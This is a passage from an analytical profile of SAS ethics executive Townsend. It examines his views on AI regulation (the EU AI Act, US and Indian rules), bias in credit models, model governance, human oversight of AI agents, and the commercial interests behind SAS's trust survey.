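In 2026, Townsend told CIO&Leader that employers who plan to replace people with AI should tell those people and explain their options. He also asked whether employees who get several times more done should gain flexibility or simply face higher targets, and left the question open.

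### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and covers many of SAS's customers, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring and hiring. In November 2024, SAS signed the European Commission's AI Pact, a voluntary promise to apply the Act's principles early. Townsend later called the company "one of the first signers", although SAS had announced that it was joining more than 130 others.

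He told the podcast that he understood both sides of the argument over the Act but, if he had to bet, would lean towards its advocates. He liked that it calls for considering in advance whom a system might fail. This differs from the position he gave Axios, since the Act imposes duties based on how a company uses a system, without waiting for the system to spread. He hasn't explained the difference, but he may have changed his mind or may think AI has now reached its critical mass.

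Townsend also cited global surveys in which people trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. He concluded that the EU was doing it best, but surveys of trust can't show who regulates best. In the interview with Singh, he suggested using the Act as a benchmark, because a company ready for the strictest rules is better placed for whatever follows. This advice also benefits SAS. On the podcast, he described AI Navigator, the governance product his team was designing, as a way to check uses of AI against the Act and rules in New York and Colorado.

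The podcast's host, Sabine van der Linden, said the Act would become fully enforceable in December 2026, a mistake that StationLM repeats in its summary. Townsend corrected her, saying that enforcement would begin in August as planned but that the high-risk duties had moved to December 2027. He was right, but he left out a later date. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the episode, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

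He was less sure about Article 50, on transparency, which he said had moved to December 2026, "if I'm not mistaken". That delay appears to be narrower than he suggested. It gives makers of generative systems already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

### US federal and state rules

Townsend has said much less about recent American law. In AI Magazine he predicted that corporate self-governance would grow in 2026 because government regulation "remains inconsistent". Three months earlier he had called regulation "necessary, but not sufficient", so he presumably doesn't see self-governance as a replacement for it.

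"Inconsistent" is a fair description of US AI regulation. Miller and Riddle, in *Congress Must Create Workable National Framework*, write that Congress left a moratorium on state AI laws out of its 2025 budget package. An attempt to add broad limits on those laws to the defence bill also failed, and Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December. A federal task force can now challenge state laws, while states including California, Colorado and Texas bring their own into force, according to Mondaq's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook*. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that many in the new Congress want stricter rules but will face a president who prefers light regulation.

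This dispute has changed what "existing law first" means in practice. Federal agencies increasingly assert that existing law is enough, as Mondaq notes, which helps the case against new state rules. Townsend's approach was to see what current law covers and then fill the gaps, but the agencies leave out the second step. He has not publicly taken a side on whether the federal government should override state rules.

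### India and the Global South

Before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Singh asked Townsend about Indian regulation. Townsend replied that SAS could comply with it and help customers do the same, but did not say what the rules should contain. India's guidelines, published in November 2025, rely mainly on existing law, much as he had recommended at Brookings.

Computing power and AI development are concentrated in the Global North, and many southern languages are missing from training data. Townsend thought countries in the Global South could benefit from adopting AI later, by learning from others and building AI around their own priorities. That is plausible for rules and applications but harder for the underlying models, because a country without the computing power to train its own has to use someone else's, along with the gaps in their training data. SAS donates software, computing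 capacity and training to students in Commonwealth countries, which helps them build skills and also introduces future customers to its products.

The summit's official themes of infrastructure, computing power and equal access were close to the problems Townsend had named. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* reported that the summit's declaration had 92 signatories, and contrasted such ambitious declarations with the slower work of building institutions to carry them out.

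### "Responsible rhetoric" and the most capable systems

At a SAS press conference in May 2023, Townsend told journalists that responsible AI "also has to include responsible rhetoric about AI". BigDATAwire reported that he wanted them to tone down their coverage and include benefits alongside risks. At the same conference he called SAS's trustworthy AI platform the most comprehensive "on the planet, bar none", and weeks earlier he had warned of "Jim Crow 3.0", so he evidently objects more to predictions of catastrophe than to strong language in general. Frightening coverage can make people give up on a subject, but it can also get them involved. Townsend himself moved into AI ethics partly because of documentaries that alarmed him.

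Townsend told the Senate that "doomsday" predictions distract from harms already happening, and that there was "no evidence" for the end of humanity. But he added that it would be "shortsighted to discount the concerns of so many AI experts". He proposed funding work on extreme threats according to their probability, with most of the effort going to present problems. This leaves out the severity of a threat, which insurers and safety engineers weigh along with its likelihood. By their method, even an improbable catastrophe could justify a large budget.

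His tone had hardly changed by November 2025. According to the Kenan Institute's *Dean's Speaker Series*, he told a university audience that he expected neither a life of writing poems on the beach nor a society "subservient to droids".

Townsend rarely discusses the most capable AI systems. SAS doesn't train generative models, and he told Singh that their harms are more likely to originate with the companies that do. California's SB-53 requires those companies to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and took effect in January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Townsend has made no known public comment on the law. On the podcast, he briefly mentioned Fable, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of a developer adding safeguards, in this case against dangerous questions about biology.

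He was more forceful about AI agents, which act with limited human direction. He insisted that people remain accountable for whatever they build, and he rejected legal personhood for AI because it would give designers even more power. When van der Linden asked how one person could oversee 10,000 agents, Townsend replied that an organisation must find a way to govern them or "stop until you can". That is the strictest limit he has proposed, and it applies to organisations that deploy agents. He did not say whether developers should stop training more powerful models if they cannot control them.

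## Views on trust and governance inside organisations

Townsend bases most of his advice to companies on an argument he gave Weldon in 2022: "If people won't trust it, they won't adopt it." To earn trust, an organisation has to show that someone oversees its AI, tests it and answers for it. Governance therefore helps a company get more out of AI. In 2026 he told CIO&Leader that governance speeds up innovation by giving it direction. He called governance "scaling judgment", meaning that once a company knows the right thing to do, it writes that into its procedures.

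In a 2023 talk that SAS wrote up, Townsend used hospitals as an example, saying that health care professionals won't use AI unless they can trust it to be accurate and explainable. SAS and Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had built a model that helps doctors judge whether a patient can safely go home after major cancer surgery. A doctor who distrusts the model will keep the patient in, so even an accurate model won't benefit the hospital.

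The weak point, which Townsend accepts, is that people often trust AI nobody has checked. He told Singh that a human-like interface encourages trust, and that companies afraid of missing out treat governance as an afterthought. So companies adopt AI without waiting for governance, like the banks that, according to SAS, expect to hand AI decisions they can't explain.

The argument works better for keeping trust than for winning it. Townsend also says that harm from AI can destroy trust quickly and that rebuilding it is very hard. In that case, governance is closer to insurance, since it takes time at the start and is useful when something would otherwise have gone wrong.

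### The ZIP code example

Townsend's clearest example of what can go wrong is a credit model. From the 1930s, US federal agencies and banks marked certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as too risky for mortgages, often in red on a map. Congress outlawed this practice, called redlining, in 1968, but by then families who couldn't get mortgages had missed decades of rising house prices and had less wealth to borrow against or leave to their children.

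A model trained on loan records learns the effects of this history but not the causes. Suppose 10% of borrowers in a formerly redlined ZIP code default, against 5% next door, and the bank's limit is 7%. If the model relies heavily on the ZIP code, the bank turns down everyone who applies from there, including the 90% who would have repaid. Because the bank never lends to them, its records never show that they would have repaid.

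Townsend told Weldon that such a lender is "marginalizing a whole community of folks" who could have met their obligations. He also objected that automation takes the loan officer out of the process, but this can also be an advantage, since loan officers helped carry out redlining.

Deleting the ZIP code has a limited effect because an applicant's school, employer and length of credit history carry some of the same information, and the model can pick up the old pattern from them. This supports Townsend's view that nobody can strip out bias, because all data comes from humans. He told CIO&Leader that technologists shouldn't try to, but they can still detect it, measure it and reduce the harm.

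He also said that "some bias is okay", because women and men have different medical needs and treatments should reflect them. He made a similar case on a podcast with Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school. Here "bias" means any systematic difference, and few people would object to a medical model that takes sex into account. But a credit model that gives lower scores to applicants from redlined ZIP codes may also be more accurate on average, so accuracy can't determine which differences are acceptable. Townsend leaves that decision to the customer.

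### Bias checks, model cards and monitoring

In a bias check, the bank compares the model's decisions across groups, such as how often it refuses Black and white applicants with similar finances. This is difficult because US lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. They also can't count the people they wrongly refused, because those people never got a loan to repay.

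In the Senate statement, Townsend wanted providers to look for bias in the data, during development, and throughout use until the model is retired. He told CIO&Leader that how often they check should depend on how the model is used. In his view, banks should check loan models routinely and health care providers should check theirs more often, but a construction company may not need to. Basing the frequency on use is sound, but the construction example isn't, because construction companies may use AI to screen job applicants.

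The model card for the ZIP code model would record which loans the model learned from, how well it performs and how the bank intended to use it. A reader could then notice that the data cover formerly redlined areas, or that someone is using a mortgage model to set credit card limits. Townsend recommends cards for company boards, which need an overview of the most important models and their risks. SAS's software generates cards automatically and can fill in the accuracy figures, but the reader has to know about redlining to see why the ZIP code matters.

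Monitoring deals with decay, which occurs when a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. If a large employer opens in the ZIP code, defaults may fall while the model keeps predicting the old rate. The bank can catch this by comparing predictions with actual repayments. Townsend described a dashboard that shows when any of a company's critical models starts to drift. But this kind of monitoring detects change, so it will not flag a model whose unfairness has stayed the same since the bank installed it. The bank still needs to repeat the bias checks.

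### Governing uses as well as models

Townsend's Senate statement was mostly about models, but by 2026 he was telling companies to start with what they use AI for. A general-purpose model such as Claude can summarise a meeting or advise a customer about a debt, and the possible harm differs greatly between the two. For each use, he wants leaders to ask what its purpose is, how far they are willing to take it and whom it might fail.

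SAS built this idea into AI Navigator, which it announced in April 2026. Customers register each use of AI, then the model or agent behind it and the policies that apply. They therefore govern uses in addition to models, which makes sense because a fault in one model can affect everything a company does with it.

Evidence from medicine supports this. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, reported that the effects of a medical AI tool depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that worked well elsewhere will work well on its own wards.

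Townsend is cautious about generative AI in critical work. He told CIO&Leader that it is probabilistic, and that a company that needs close to 100% accuracy can't accept 95%. For such work he preferred predictive models, which are SAS's traditional business. But a predictive credit model is also probabilistic and misjudges some people. A better reason for his preference is that a bank can measure errors more easily in predictions of default than in free text.

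He organises his advice around four pillars: compliance, operations, culture, and oversight by senior people from different departments. He thinks many companies go wrong in operations because they try to add AI to processes designed for people, using data they haven't cleaned. He suggests beginning with repetitive, laborious tasks. "Don't go try to solve for cancer," he told The Bridgecast.

Townsend told SAS's 2026 conference that governance must be "convenient rather than a drag", according to TechRepublic's *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise*. In the April announcement he said the biggest risk to a governance programme was a tool too complex for anyone to use. Staff do get round cumbersome rules, but a process that never delays anything probably isn't stopping much, and some checks, such as the second signature on a large payment, work because they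 are inconvenient.

### People in charge of agents

Townsend wants a "human in the lead" when AI agents act. The more common phrase, "human in the loop", can mean that an agent prepares 200 loan decisions and a bank employee clicks "approve" on each, perhaps eventually without reading them. In SAS's 2026 press release *For agentic AI ROI, invest in human judgment*, Townsend said that oversight can't be "a ceremonial checkpoint" at the end of an automated process and that people should be involved in design and governance too. The bank, for example, would decide beforehand what the agent may do and which applications must go to a person.

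His reason, according to TechRepublic, is that AI is good at optimisation but "lacks judgment" when values compete. Models' judgment may improve, but the case for human responsibility would still hold because a bank can't dismiss an AI agent and a court can't punish one.

Townsend has given companies useful questions to ask about AI agents, such as what data the agents can reach and what they bring back from outside. On The Bridgecast he warned that senior employees who use AI heavily can produce so much that hiring juniors seems unnecessary. When those employees eventually leave, nobody is ready to replace them. This would also weaken oversight, since people usually learn to judge work by doing it.

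### The survey behind the trust gap

The main evidence SAS cites comes from its *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), for which it commissioned the market research firm IDC to survey 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders around the world, with a focus on banking, insurance, life sciences and government. IDC asked what organisations wanted from AI, how they used it, what state their data was in and how they governed it. It then scored organisations on trustworthiness, meaning practices such as explainability and risk management, and on impact, meaning the benefits they said they had gained.

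The report's headline finding was that 78% claimed to trust AI fully, while only 40% had invested in making it demonstrably trustworthy. The second figure is unclear, because elsewhere in the report 40% is the share of organisations at an "advanced" level of trustworthiness or higher. A company can invest without reaching that level, and more than four in five planned to invest more.

IDC also sorted organisations by whether their trust in AI matched their safeguards:

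| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High trust in AI | 9% | 35% |
| Low trust in AI | 11% | 45% |

IDC called the two mismatched groups, 46% in total, the "trust dilemma". TechRepublic reported Townsend as saying that almost half of AI users like its promise but hesitate to hand over control. At best, that describes the 11% of organisations that trusted AI less than their safeguards justified. About three times as many trusted it too much. This weakens the claim that governance increases adoption, but strengthens the case for governance as a way to prevent harm.

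SAS also links governance to profit. Organisations that prioritise trustworthy AI are 60% more likely to double their return on AI projects, according to the announcement in BizTechReports' *Trust in GenAI surges globally despite gaps in AI safeguards* (2025). The UK version, SAS's *Study*, makes the more careful claim that they are 60% more likely "to report" doubling it. Neither version gives the rate for other organisations, so the comparison could be 16% against 10%, or 80% against 50%.

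A year later, Lagonsin (2026) reported a much larger number in *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance*, citing a SAS and IDC finding that organisations with strong "trust management" were 15 times more likely to report strong returns. The increase presumably reflects different definitions, since the benefits of governance are unlikely to have grown that much in a year.

Across the 23 countries and regions in the 2025 report, average scores for trustworthiness and impact have a correlation of about 0.5, so one statistically explains roughly a quarter of the variation in the other. Canada scored 3.52 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 3.01 for impact, while South Africa scored 2.72 and 3.24. The report presents Australia and New Zealand as proof of the value of governance, but their trustworthiness score of 3.01 is almost exactly average.

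The survey shows that governance accompanies better reported results, but not that it causes them. Experienced companies may be better at both governing AI and getting results from it, and IDC found that more mature users of AI invest more in responsible AI. Successful projects may also fund governance, and managers who are proud of their AI may rate everything about it generously. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow similar companies over time as some introduced governance and others didn't.

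Singh put this objection to Townsend, who didn't really answer it. He cited the finding that companies aiming to improve customer experience, market share or resilience reported higher returns than those trying to cut costs. That finding compares business goals and has no bearing on whether spending on ethics pays. He added that, "regardless of causality", better relationships with customers increase trust. He then said that SAS has a "duty to care", which means doing right whether or not it brings in revenue. This is a better answer because it doesn't depend on the survey. But in the April 2026 announcement he again called governance "a growth driver".

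### SAS's commercial interest

SAS put AI Navigator on sale on 5 October, with the first six months free (SAS, 2026). The company commissioned the survey that found a gap in governance, its ethics chief explains the gap to customers, and it sells a product his team helped design to close it. The April announcement also cited the survey. Customers therefore have good reason to want other evidence before they follow the advice.

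The outside experts in Lagonsin's account of the launch are less independent than they look. Kathy Lange of IDC, who praised SAS's centralised approach, was also one of the four analysts who introduced the survey report. Michel van Genderen, an intensive care doctor at Erasmus, tested the product and gave it measured praise, calling it "a promising foundation". But Erasmus and SAS run an AI laboratory together, and van Genderen has written papers with Townsend.

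Townsend says a company can do well and do good at the same time, and he is open about the commercial side. In the 2023 talk, one of his four pillars was "platform", which included treating trustworthy AI as "a market in which we can do well financially". By 2026, "operations" had replaced "platform". Some of his advice could cost SAS sales. He told CIO&Leader that a company should keep doing what it already does unless AI produces something better or different.

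None of this shows that customers need to buy governance software. NIST's framework is free, and a small company could list its uses of AI in a spreadsheet. A bank with hundreds of models has a stronger case for buying a tool, from SAS or another vendor.

Angus and colleagues offer mixed support for Townsend's argument. They thought the main obstacle to many clinical AI tools was that health systems didn't believe the tools offered enough value, and that lack of trust was another. Negative findings about consumer health apps didn't seem to have slowed the market. But they also cited a sepsis alert system that was released without peer-reviewed evaluation and then missed many cases and raised many false alarms, which is a good argument for evaluating tools before release.

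They also found that most standards for responsible AI cover safety monitoring or compliance with procedures, not whether outcomes improve. This is a problem for any governance programme, including one that uses AI Navigator, because a hospital, for example, can have a complete inventory and every approval in order without knowing whether its patients are better off.

### The JAMA publication

The report by Angus and colleagues appeared in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal. According to SAS's biography of Townsend, he has "been published in JAMA", but the biography gives no title and the publication remains unidentified. He is not a named author of the Angus report, and the list of participants in the meeting behind it is in a separate supplement.

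Townsend co-wrote two papers on medical AI. *Charting a new course in healthcare* (van Genderen, van de Sande and colleagues, 2024), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, proposed registering medical algorithms early to increase trust and transparency. Its twelve authors included people from the World Health Organization and Microsoft. *The imperative of diversity and equity for the adoption of responsible AI* (Hilling, Ihaddouchen and colleagues), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, is closer in theme to the ZIP code example. It lists Townsend under both SAS and NAIAC.
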